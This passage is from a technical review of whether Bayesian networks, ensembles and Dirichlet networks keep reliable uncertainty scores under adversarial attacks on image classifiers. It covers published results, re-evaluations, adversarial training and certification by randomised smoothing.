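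The proof covers two classes and training data without ambiguous images. Choose a small number $\epsilon$, such as 0.1 (here a probability, not a perturbation budget), and call a prediction confident if one class has a mean probability above $1-\epsilon$. The network fits the training data perfectly and its output is continuous, so around each training image there is a ball in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the second property gives

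$$H(\bar p) \ge I > H(\epsilon),$$

where $H(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a prediction that gives one class a probability of $\epsilon$, or 0.325 nats for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Entropy above that level means that both classes have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Every input is therefore either inside a ball and correctly classified, or outside the balls and uncertain.

Mutual information appears in the proof only as a lower bound on predictive entropy. Assuming high predictive entropy away from the data would work just as well, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer mutual information as a score. (Gal and Smith note that a version for ambiguous training data would have to use mutual information.)

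The second property is also slightly too strong, because no continuous network can meet it exactly. Continuity keeps the top probability at $1-\epsilon$ or higher on the outer edge of the balls, so predictive entropy there is at most $H(\epsilon)$, and mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Requiring a predictive entropy of at least $H(\epsilon)$ outside the balls fixes the proof.

Gal and Smith use points on two concentric spheres, one for each class, to show why both properties are needed. A network whose predictions don't change under rotation can learn to classify both spheres from one training point on each, but if it is not Bayesian, it may still be confident about points far from either sphere. A Bayesian network without this invariance would avoid confident errors, but it would be uncertain about almost every point outside its training data.

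The first property is hard to build in or even to check, because nobody can list all the changes that leave the label of a natural photograph the same. The second property, that uncertainty rises quickly enough away from the data, is an assumption, and whether it holds depends on the architecture and the prior. Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove that any network with these properties exists. They consider approximate inference the main obstacle, because image networks already generalise well to new images.

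### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

Gal and Smith made an artificial dataset to compare uncertainty with the true probability of an image. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit into two numbers, placed a smooth probability distribution over the codes for 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 random codes into images. Attacks on an ordinary network made the images less probable under this distribution. On a grid of decoded images, an HMC network had higher mutual information for the less probable ones.

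These results fit the off-manifold argument, but every image on the grid is an output of the decoder. An attacker's pixel changes produce images that the decoder would not make, so high mutual information on improbable decoded images does not guarantee high mutual information on attacked ones.

Gal and Smith then attacked the HMC network directly with the momentum method and compared the effect with noise of the same size.

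| Network and budget | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The ordinary network's entropy was high at the smaller budget and nearly zero at the larger one, as expected if the attack first reached the decision boundary and then passed it. The HMC network's entropy was still rising at the larger budget, and the attack changed only a few more labels than noise did.

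The attack on the HMC network was weak, however, because it drew only one new set of weights for each gradient. Zimmermann found this much less effective than averaging over many draws. Momentum partly averages the gradients across steps, but a stronger attack might have moved the images further past the boundary. The HMC network was also far more sensitive to noise than the ordinary one. At a budget of 0.2, its entropy was almost as high after noise as after the attack, so entropy would have been a poor way to distinguish noisy images from attacked ones.

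On the full MNIST data, Gal and Smith mapped the mutual information of HMC and dropout networks over the space of two-number codes. In some regions far from any digit, dropout's mutual information was almost zero but HMC's was not. An attacker can look for these gaps without gradients by decoding a grid of codes, measuring the network's certainty about each image, and keeping the certain ones furthest from the training data. This produced meaningless images with a class probability above 0.9 in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. The test used only 15 generated images, so the difference may be due to chance.

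An ensemble of dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, filled some of the gaps. An ensemble of ordinary networks had more gaps, so separate training runs do not guarantee disagreement far from the data. The dropout ensemble was also somewhat harder to attack. At a budget of 0.1, the momentum attack changed 26% of MNIST labels when the ensemble had four members, down from 37%. At 0.175, it changed 79%, down from 91%.

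The most encouraging result comes from photographs of cats and dogs. Gal and Smith put dropout before every convolutional layer of a VGG13 network, so the samples differed from the first layers onwards. Mutual information detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.63 using one such network and 0.77 using an ensemble of five. For successful attacks alone, the values were 0.61 and 0.74. This suggests that more varied samples make mutual information a better detector.

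However, Gal and Smith followed the set-up of the earlier cats-and-dogs experiment, in which Feng and colleagues found wrongly clipped noisy images and leaking batch statistics. If Gal and Smith reused the code, the same errors could have inflated both AUROCs. They also call the attack the fast gradient method in one place and the momentum method in another, and they give no results for predictive entropy.

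### Gradients that cancel

The second theorem, from *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, concerns the attacker's gradient. Like the off-manifold argument, it assumes that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Training data determine a network's output on the surface, but not how the output changes when an input moves off it. For any very wide network that fits the data, there is another that gives the same outputs on the surface and has the opposite gradient perpendicular to it. If the posterior gives both networks equal weight, their perpendicular gradients cancel in the average.

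The existence of an opposite network does not establish that the posterior gives it equal weight. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore describe the earlier result as a conjecture and prove a version of it under stronger assumptions. They use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The average function in its posterior has the form

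$$m(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x, x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs, the $\alpha_i$ are fixed numbers, and the kernel $K$ measures similarity. In the simplest case, $K(x,x_i) = g(x\cdot x_i)$ for some smooth function $g$. If all the data lie in a flat subspace and $v$ is a direction perpendicular to it, then

$$v\cdot\nabla_x\, g(x\cdot x_i) = g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i) = 0 .$$

For a training set of any size, every term in the sum has zero slope in the direction $v$, so the average output does too. Unlimited data are needed only to make the network accurate everywhere on the surface, so that an attacker gains nothing by moving along it either.

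Both papers describe the result as a vanishing gradient of the loss, but the statement about outputs is more informative. Where a smooth loss is exactly zero, it is at its minimum, so each network's loss gradient is zero even without averaging.

Assuming that the data lie in a flat subspace is a severe restriction. Most of the 784 pixels vary across the MNIST images, so few directions are perpendicular to the smallest flat subspace containing all the images, and these are mainly changes to border pixels that are always black. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces too, because with many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, but they do not prove this.

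If the assumptions hold, a label attack that starts at a clean image has no gradient to follow, but harmful perturbations may still exist nearby. The average gradient can be non-zero a short distance from the surface, and an attacker could get there with a random first step or by using gradients from another network. In a finite network, the gradients also do not cancel completely, and FGSM takes a full step however small the remaining gradient is, because it uses only the sign.

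### What cancellation means for mutual information

Neither paper derives anything about mutual information, but Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the gradients cancel only on average and that their variance generally stays above zero, so a step off the surface makes the samples' predictions diverge.

Suppose two posterior samples both assign log-odds of 3 to the true class on a clean image, and a perpendicular step changes these to $3+a$ and $3-a$. The average log-odds stay at 3, but mutual information rises from zero to 0.21 nats at $a = 3$ and 0.60 at $a = 6$. The averaged prediction remains correct, although its probability for the true class falls from 95% on the clean image to 52% at $a = 6$.

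In this ideal case, mutual information would detect off-manifold changes very well, but it would also be easy to raise. The cancellation protects only the predicted class, so an attacker who wanted correct answers rejected could produce a high score, without changing that class, by following the directions in which the samples differ most.

### The experiments and their re-evaluation

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on a problem with two inputs, where the data lay on a line. For networks with 512 hidden units, the average size of the gradient perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 with HMC, depending on the assumed noise in the data, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. The gradient along the line was about the same size for both, at 1.2 to 1.5.

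This agrees with the theorem, but it compares an average over many HMC samples with a single ordinary network. A comparison with an average of several ordinary networks would have shown how much of the difference comes from the Bayesian posterior. The same problem affects the image experiments in both papers, in which gradients shrank as the number of posterior samples grew. The average of 100 unrelated gradients of equal length is about a tenth as long as each one, even if the gradients don't cancel exactly.

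The main evidence for robustness was accuracy under attack. The table compares the MNIST results in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* with those Feng and colleagues obtained after correcting the code. The random attack changes every pixel by the full budget in a random direction.

| Inference method and attack | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
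| HMC, random | 85.0% | – |
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational, random | 95.6% | – |
| Variational, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

In the original HMC results, random changes did more damage than PGD, which is a warning sign. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* attributes this to vanishing gradients, but a numerical fault would produce the same pattern. If a gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD would leave the image unchanged, whereas the random attack always changes it. Feng and colleagues found that overflow had turned many gradients into zeros.

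The re-evaluation corrected the coding errors but also used a stronger attack, so the fall from 97.0% to 2.2% does not isolate the effect of the errors. The original PGD attack had a budget of 0.1 and 15 steps. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps and, according to their description of the corrected attack, a budget of 0.3.

At the original budget of 0.1, Bortolussi and colleagues report that the HMC network kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. Their attack still averaged gradients across samples, which weakens it. Feng and colleagues criticise both papers, but the code they print comes from the earlier one, so it is unclear how much the other errors affected these figures.

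Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks in their own tests with smaller budgets, where accuracy varied substantially with the random seed and the training settings. At a budget of 0.3, PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0.6% for their HMC network and 1.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. HMC may therefore still give some protection at a budget of 0.1, but there is no good evidence that it does at the standard budget of 0.3.

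Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from how the network's outputs change when the input changes slightly. It was less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones, and least effective on those sampled with HMC. ZOO does not use the gradient code, so errors in that code would not affect it. However, it would also struggle if the outputs were so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the input had no measurable effect.

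None of these experiments refutes either version of the theorem, because a finite network trained on 60,000 digits lies outside the assumptions.

### What deep ensembles capture

Deep ensembles are another way to get varied samples. Jain and Bates separated the mutual information of a network's prediction into a part caused by random choices in training and a part caused by the particular sample of data. They trained an ensemble on each of several randomly reweighted copies of the training set. Disagreement within an ensemble measures the effect of training randomness, and disagreement between the averages of different ensembles measures the effect of the data.

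The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across test inputs. The last column is the rank correlation between the mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble and the training part.

| Task | Data part relative to training part | Ordinary ensemble relative to training part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
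| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

An ordinary deep ensemble thus captures most of the training part and misses the data part, which is smaller in every task. These figures probably overstate the data part, because averaging over ten members, or four for ImageNet, leaves some training randomness that the calculation attributes to the data. Under the variance approximation to mutual information, this adds about 0.10 to the first column, or 0.25 for ImageNet.

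The test inputs were not attacked, and the method's theory may not extend to attacked inputs. Jain and Bates prove that retraining on reweighted data gives the correct Bayesian mutual information as the training set grows, provided that the data eventually determine the network's parameters. In that case, disagreement shrinks everywhere, even away from the data. The cancellation theorem instead relies on many networks fitting the data equally well but behaving differently elsewhere, so disagreement off the surface persists however much data there is.

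*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* predicts that retraining networks on resampled data will not protect them. Resampling changes what the networks learn along the data surface, but attacks tend to move inputs off it. Different random starting points might make the networks differ more off the surface, but Jain and Bates did not measure that.

### Members with shared weaknesses

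Ensemble members can differ considerably and still fail together. Suppose that $T$ members have log-odds gradients of equal length $G$, and that every pair of gradients has cosine similarity $\rho$. If the attacker moves the input along the average gradient, each member's log-odds change at the same rate:

$$G\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}} .$$

To first order, the attack therefore creates no additional disagreement, even if the gradients are all at right angles. Diversity only increases how far the attacker must move the input. The table compares this distance with the distance needed to attack a single member.

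| Cosine similarity | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times | 3.2 times | No finite distance |
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.04 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |

The cancellation theorem corresponds to the top right entry, where infinitely many gradients have no component in common. Any shared component limits the protection, and members beyond the first few add little.

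Real networks share weaknesses, which is why Galil and El-Yaniv could attack an ensemble through substitute networks. Attacks did less damage when the substitutes' architecture differed from the ensemble's, which suggests that mixing architectures within an ensemble would reduce the weaknesses its members share.

Ensemble members will disagree if some are more sensitive to the attack than others, but a strong attack can eventually make them all confident in the wrong class, as in the earlier example of three posterior samples. An ensemble is most likely to reveal an attack when the perturbation budget is too small to fool every member, or when the attacker has access to only some of them.

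### How much inference quality matters

The best evidence that inference quality matters comes from Feng and colleagues' detection tests, where HMC was the only method whose entropy ranking stayed above chance under PGD, and only on MNIST. Their HMC samples may still have represented the posterior poorly. The network had about 100,000 weights, and the simulation discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, taking 20 steps of size 0.001 for each. If the simulated particle had unit mass, as is common, random motion would shift a typical weight by only about 0.02 between samples, so the 100 samples may all lie near one solution. Samples from a chain that travelled further could disagree more under attack. Feng and colleagues also leave open how larger networks trained with HMC would behave.

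On present evidence, better inference and more varied samples reduce confident predictions far from the data and make some attacks harder, but they have not kept uncertainty scores reliable against an attacker who follows the gradient of the averaged prediction within a standard perturbation budget. Isolating the effect of the posterior would require attacking HMC, dropout and deep ensembles of the same architecture in this way, checking that the HMC samples come from distinct solutions, and comparing mutual information with entropy on the resulting errors.

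## Training, batch tests and certificates

More accurate posteriors have not kept uncertainty scores reliable under strong attacks, so researchers have also tried training networks on attacked images and proving limits on how much an attack can change a score. A system that receives many inputs can test them together. Much of the work on training uses networks that compute entropy and mutual information in a single forward pass, without sampling weights.

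### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. A Dirichlet network outputs one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers fix the whole distribution. Their sum $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence. The mean probability of class $k$ is $\bar p_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and a larger $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around the mean. Lists drawn from this distribution take the place of the predictions from posterior samples, so the usual measures have exact formulas:

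$$I = \sum_k \bar p_k\big[\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\log \bar p_k\big], \qquad V_k = \frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{\alpha_0+1},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Four outputs for a two-class problem show how the measures depend on the evidence.

| $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance of each class |
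|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.0833 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.693 | 0.024 | 0.0119 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.199 | 0.021 | 0.0023 |
| 190 and 10 | 0.199 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

Mutual information hardly changes between the second and third rows, which have the same total evidence $\alpha_0$ but very different means. More generally, if no $\alpha_k$ is below 1, mutual information in a ten-class problem always lies between about $3.7/\alpha_0$ and $4.5/\alpha_0$. In such a network it is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse of the total evidence, whereas in a Bayesian network it depends on how much separately sampled predictions differ.

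The network learns $\alpha_0$ from a training loss, which does not guarantee that $\alpha_0$ tracks epistemic uncertainty. *Improved Evidential Deep Learning via a Mixture of Dirichlet Distributions* (2024) points out that the epistemic uncertainty of existing designs does not vanish even with unlimited data. A Dirichlet network is also easier to attack than a Bayesian one in one respect. It has a single set of weights, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient of any score without averaging over samples.

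### Four Dirichlet networks under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four designs that differ mainly in how they learn the evidence.

PostNet estimates the density of each class's training data around an input in a small feature space. PriorNet learns to match target distributions. For familiar images, the target $\alpha$ is about 10 for the right class and 1 for the others. For a set of unfamiliar training images, it is 1 for every class. DDNet learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble of five networks. EvNet, from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, minimises the expected squared error of the class probabilities.

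The test data were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sets of tabular measurements, one of motor currents and one of image regions. Attack radii ranged from 0.1 to 4. The radius must be the overall length of the perturbation, because a per-pixel limit of 1 would allow any image, and accuracy on MNIST was still at least 90% at a radius of 1. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by 0.018, or about 4.6/255.

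Kopetzki and colleagues first tested whether certainty still identified correct answers after a PGD label attack. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the most certain answers are the correct ones. With total evidence as the measure of certainty, the area was between 93% and 99% on clean CIFAR-10 images and between 1% and 25% at an attack radius of 1.

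Most of that collapse comes from lower accuracy rather than a worse ranking, because a random ranking gives an area equal to the fraction of correct answers. The table compares the areas (in percent) at a radius of 1 with those from random and fully reversed rankings.

| Model | Random ranking (equals accuracy) | Reversed ranking | Total evidence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
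| PriorNet | 37.9 | 21.9 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| DDNet | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| EvNet | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The ranking also failed. Six of the eight results are close to complete reversal. PriorNet's results are the most informative because the network still classified more than a third of the images correctly. Even on clean images, PriorNet's mutual information did worse than random ranking, with an area of 82.7% against 88.2%.

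At a radius of 0.2, DDNet classified 59.1% of the images correctly, and its mutual information was still useful, with an area of 77.2%. PriorNet classified 68.4% correctly, but its mutual information gave an area of only 51.4%.

### Detecting the attacks

The second test measured how well the scores separate attacked images from clean ones. With equal numbers of each, a random score has an area under the precision-recall curve of 50%, and a score that ranks every clean image above every attacked one has 30.7%. At a radius of 4 on CIFAR-10, mutual information scored 35.5% for PriorNet, 31.3% for DDNet and 42.2% for EvNet. The models mostly assigned more evidence to the attacked images than to the clean ones, as expected when a label attack has moved images far past the decision boundary.

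Detection worked much better on MNIST, but some of the detected attacks had failed to fool the network. At a radius of 1, PriorNet's mutual information detected attacked digits with an area under the curve of 96.9%, although the network still classified 93.9% of those digits correctly, so rejecting the flagged digits would have discarded mainly correct answers.

PostNet's apparent exception on CIFAR-10 is weak support for mutual information, because a numerical fault is a likely cause. At a radius of 4, PostNet's mutual information detected attacks with an area of 80.7%, compared with 31.2% for its total evidence. The two scores should rank inputs almost identically if no $\alpha_k$ is below 1, and they do for the other three models. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, PostNet's scores disagreed in the opposite direction, at 36.7% for mutual information and 92.6% for total evidence. A fault could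 arise because the formula for mutual information subtracts nearly equal logarithms and PostNet's evidence can be very large.

PostNet's detection of large perturbations in the motor data is more convincing. At a radius of 4, the area was about 99% with all three scores that Kopetzki and colleagues tried. They attribute this to PostNet's density estimate, which falls when an attack moves an input far from all the training data.

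Finally, they used PGD to attack the scores themselves. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and had to recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. One score was differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. Another, which they call distributional uncertainty, is evidently mutual information, since their only other measure is the total evidence. The table gives AUROCs before and after attacking the unfamiliar images with a radius of 0.5, equivalent to about 2.3/255 per colour value.

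| Model | Differential entropy, no attack | Differential entropy, attacked | Mutual information, no attack | Mutual information, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| PriorNet | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DDNet | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| EvNet | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Each attack targeted the score that the detector used. Mutual information performed worse than differential entropy for three of the four models, and every AUROC under attack was below chance. Attacking the familiar images instead, to make them look unfamiliar, had a similar effect.

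### Adding attacked images to the training data

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, usually with their correct labels. Kopetzki and colleagues tried this with PGD attacks on the label, PGD attacks on differential entropy, and random noise. Training against label attacks raised PriorNet's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 37.9% to 46.4% at a radius of 1, but changed the other models' accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

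It made PriorNet harder to fool about the label, but it also left the network almost useless for recognising unfamiliar images. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a radius of only 0.1, the precision-recall area for recognising them fell from about 40% to 17%, close to the 15.4% that the worst models reached under the strongest attacks.

Training a classifier to resist attacks on its predicted labels does not necessarily protect its confidence scores. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty* (2024) reports attacks that severely damage the reliability of these scores without changing accuracy, even in classifiers trained this way.

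### Training networks to be uncertain

A different approach is to specify how uncertain the network should be about attacked images. Malinin and Gales do this with PriorNets in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, after changing how the network learns its targets.

The original loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to the network's output, handles ambiguous images badly. Suppose a training image belongs equally often to two classes, so half the targets are $(10, 1)$ and half are $(1, 10)$. The best single Dirichlet under the original loss has both parameters near 0.43 and a mutual information of 0.33 nats. The network therefore learns to treat an ambiguous but familiar image as if it were unfamiliar. Reversing the direction of the divergence makes the best output the average of the targets, $(5.5, 5.5)$. Its predictive entropy is still 0.693 nats,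 but its mutual information is only 0.04.

The new loss can give attacked images a high-uncertainty target without also giving one to ambiguous clean images. Malinin and Gales found that, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an attacker needed more computation to change the prediction and evade detection than against adversarial training or Monte Carlo dropout. The extra computation does not rule out such an attack.

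### Restoring uncertainty in CLIP

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP because label attacks had made its predictions less uncertain. CLIP compares an image with a text description of each class and chooses the one with the highest cosine similarity $c_k$, which measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction. Lu and colleagues turn the similarities into evidence:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\Big(\frac{c_k+1}{\tau'}\Big), \qquad \tau' = 0.07 .$$

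A higher temperature does not change the predicted class, but it makes the probabilities less extreme. CLIP itself divides the similarities by a temperature of about 0.01, so a class whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is 148 times as probable. At a temperature of 0.07, the same difference makes it only twice as probable.

Lu and colleagues train the model by attacking each image, then pulling the attacked image's whole Dirichlet distribution towards that of the clean image. Earlier methods pulled the attacked image only towards the text for the right class, which discards information about similar classes, such as wolves and dogs. The training changes only the half of the model that processes images. Across 16 image datasets, they report better-calibrated uncertainty under attack, with competitive robustness and little loss of accuracy on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 illustration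 uses a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

The absolute size of this evidence has no clear meaning. With ten classes and typical CLIP similarities of around 0.25, the total evidence is over 500 million and the mutual information is about $10^{-8}$ nats. Differences between images may still be informative, but a threshold chosen for a Bayesian network would accept every image.

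### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, train a Dirichlet network specifically for selective prediction. Their loss has a term for clean images and a term for stability under attack:

$$\underbrace{-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)}_{\text{clean image}} \;+\; \beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha^{\mathrm{adv}}\big).$$

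The first part is the ordinary log loss of the mean prediction. The second penalises evidence for wrong classes, because $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ with the evidence for the true class $y$ removed. The last part is a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for the clean and attacked images. In each training step, PGD first searches for the perturbation that maximises this divergence.

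The penalty uses logarithms so that it limits relative changes. If no $\log\alpha_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, the total evidence changes by at most a factor of $e^{\rho}$ and each mean probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. This explains the design but does not guarantee anything about new images, because $\rho$ is not bounded after training.

Sournac and colleagues compared their method with six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255 and predictive entropy as the rejection score. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of strong label attacks. Their main metric is AUGRC, the fraction of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all coverages. For an error rate $e$,

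$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,e(1-e),$$

so one can recover the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. The last column below comes from this formula. TRADES and IKL-AT train for consistency between clean and attacked predictions, EMFF combines evidence from several sets of features, and AWP also perturbs the weights during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | AUROC under attack |
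|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.975 |
| Adversarial training with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 11.6% | 0.965 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.8% | 0.930 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.932 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 14.0% | 0.932 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.970 |

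The evidential method had the lowest AUGRC and the highest clean accuracy, although ordinary training reaches about 95% on clean CIFAR-10 images. It ranked errors better than the TRADES variants and IKL-AT did, but no better than plain adversarial training. Its AUGRC was therefore lower than that of plain adversarial training because it made fewer errors.

The AUROCs are surprisingly high, which implies that uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions better under attack than on clean images, where the evidential method's AUROC was 0.86. Sournac and colleagues nevertheless conclude that uncertainty no longer separates them under attack. The high AUROCs may be due to how AutoAttack works. Its standard implementation returns an image unaltered if none of its attacks succeeds, so the right predictions would come from clean images and the wrong ones from altered images near a decision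 boundary. A system would not have this advantage against an attacker who alters every image.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, training on heavily augmented images and averaging the results over clean and attacked inputs. Removing the stability term reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%. Removing the weight perturbation raised AUGRC from 6.7% to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% of plain adversarial training. Much of the method's advantage thus depends on the weight perturbation, which some of its competitors lacked. AutoAttack tries only to change the predicted label, so the comparison does not show how well entropy would resist an attacker who tried to lower it.

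### Modelling the attacker

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the attack itself as uncertain. It represents the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over altered inputs $x'$, given the original input $x$ and the weights $w$. This distribution could be Gaussian noise, PGD with random settings, or a mixture of different attacks. In the training version, the posterior becomes

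$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x_i, w}\big[p(y_i \mid x', w)\big].$$

Each training label must be probable on average over the possible attacks. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one worst-case attack and one set of weights.

Averaging over attacks gives a lower loss than considering only the worst one. Suppose half the possible attacks leave the true class with a probability of 0.9 and half reduce it to 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, whereas the worst attack alone gives 2.30. A network trained on the average might therefore remain vulnerable to a rare but severe attack. But the framework's experiments suggest that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack outside it.

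A second version does not change training, but infers which clean inputs could have produced an altered input. Its simplest form averages the predictions for the training images, weighting each by how likely the attacker would be to turn that image into the observed input. This requires keeping the whole training set and knowing the probability of each possible perturbation, which nobody can compute for an iterated attack such as PGD.

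Both versions still produce a set of sampled predictions, so one can compute mutual information as before. However, the loss depends only on the probability of the right label, and minimizing it does not require the samples to disagree when an attack succeeds. If training makes every sample resist the same attacks, the samples may also fail on the same ones.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A score that barely separates attacked inputs from clean ones can still detect an attack when it is averaged over a batch of attacked inputs. If the scores of clean and attacked inputs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.6 means that the attack shifts the mean score by 0.36 standard deviations. The average over 100 attacked inputs would then be expected to lie 3.6 standard errors from the clean mean. A test that raised an alarm at three standard errors in either direction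 would detect about 72% of such batches and raise a false alarm on 0.3% of clean ones.

A batch test can also be used without knowing whether attacks raise or lower the score. In the tests by Mitros and colleagues, PGD tended to lower the entropy of an ordinary network and a dropout network but raise that of a SWAG network. Assuming the same bell curves, their AUROCs imply that the average entropy of 50 attacked images would be about 11 standard errors too low for the ordinary network, 3.3 too low for dropout and 6.4 too high for SWAG. A threshold that flags individual inputs with high entropy would help only with SWAG.

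The advantage shrinks quickly when only some of the inputs are altered. If the attacker changes 10 of the 100 inputs, the average in the first example moves by 0.36 standard errors. Detecting the attack as reliably as before would take 10,000 inputs with 1,000 of them altered. The test also cannot identify which inputs the attacker changed, so users cannot tell from it which answers to reject. It cannot help a doctor who has one scan, or any system that must answer before the batch is complete.

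Harmless changes, such as a new camera or an unusually difficult set of images, can also cause alarms because they may shift the average uncertainty as much as an attack does. An attacker who knows the test can keep the average normal by raising the uncertainty of some inputs and lowering that of others. Testing the whole distribution of scores would make this harder.

### Proving bounds with random noise

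A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given radius can succeed, whereas an experiment can show only that the attacks it used failed.

Randomised smoothing is the most widely used method for large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and takes the majority decision. If one of two decisions wins a fraction $q$ of the votes, no perturbation shorter than

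$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can change the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.23. In practice one estimates $q$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Kopetzki and colleagues used a threshold on differential entropy to decide whether an image was familiar or unfamiliar, and certified that decision. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct and certified decision at $\sigma = 0.1$, with the average radius in brackets. The familiar images come from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones are house numbers.

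| Model | Familiar, ordinary training | Unfamiliar, ordinary training | Familiar, noise in training | Unfamiliar, noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 23.6% (0.17) | 99.3% (0.23) | 63.3% (0.26) | 93.4% (0.26) |
| PriorNet | 83.2% (0.26) | 3.7% (0.10) | 1.5% (0.06) | 97.5% (0.28) |
| DDNet | 63.7% (0.24) | 27.9% (0.17) | 68.6% (0.26) | 86.3% (0.16) |
| EvNet | 53.2% (0.15) | 54.9% (0.11) | 58.9% (0.27) | 92.9% (0.27) |

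After ordinary training, most models were reliable on either familiar or unfamiliar images and poor on the other kind. Adding noise during training helped every model except PriorNet. A certificate proves only that a decision is stable, so a wrong decision can also be certified. For PostNet with ordinary training, 74.9% of the familiar images were certified as unfamiliar.

The certified radii are also small. An attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, more than six times the largest average radius in the table. More noise gave larger radii, but often worse results on one kind of image. In the published version of the study, Kopetzki and colleagues report that median smoothing improved robustness much more than adversarial training did.

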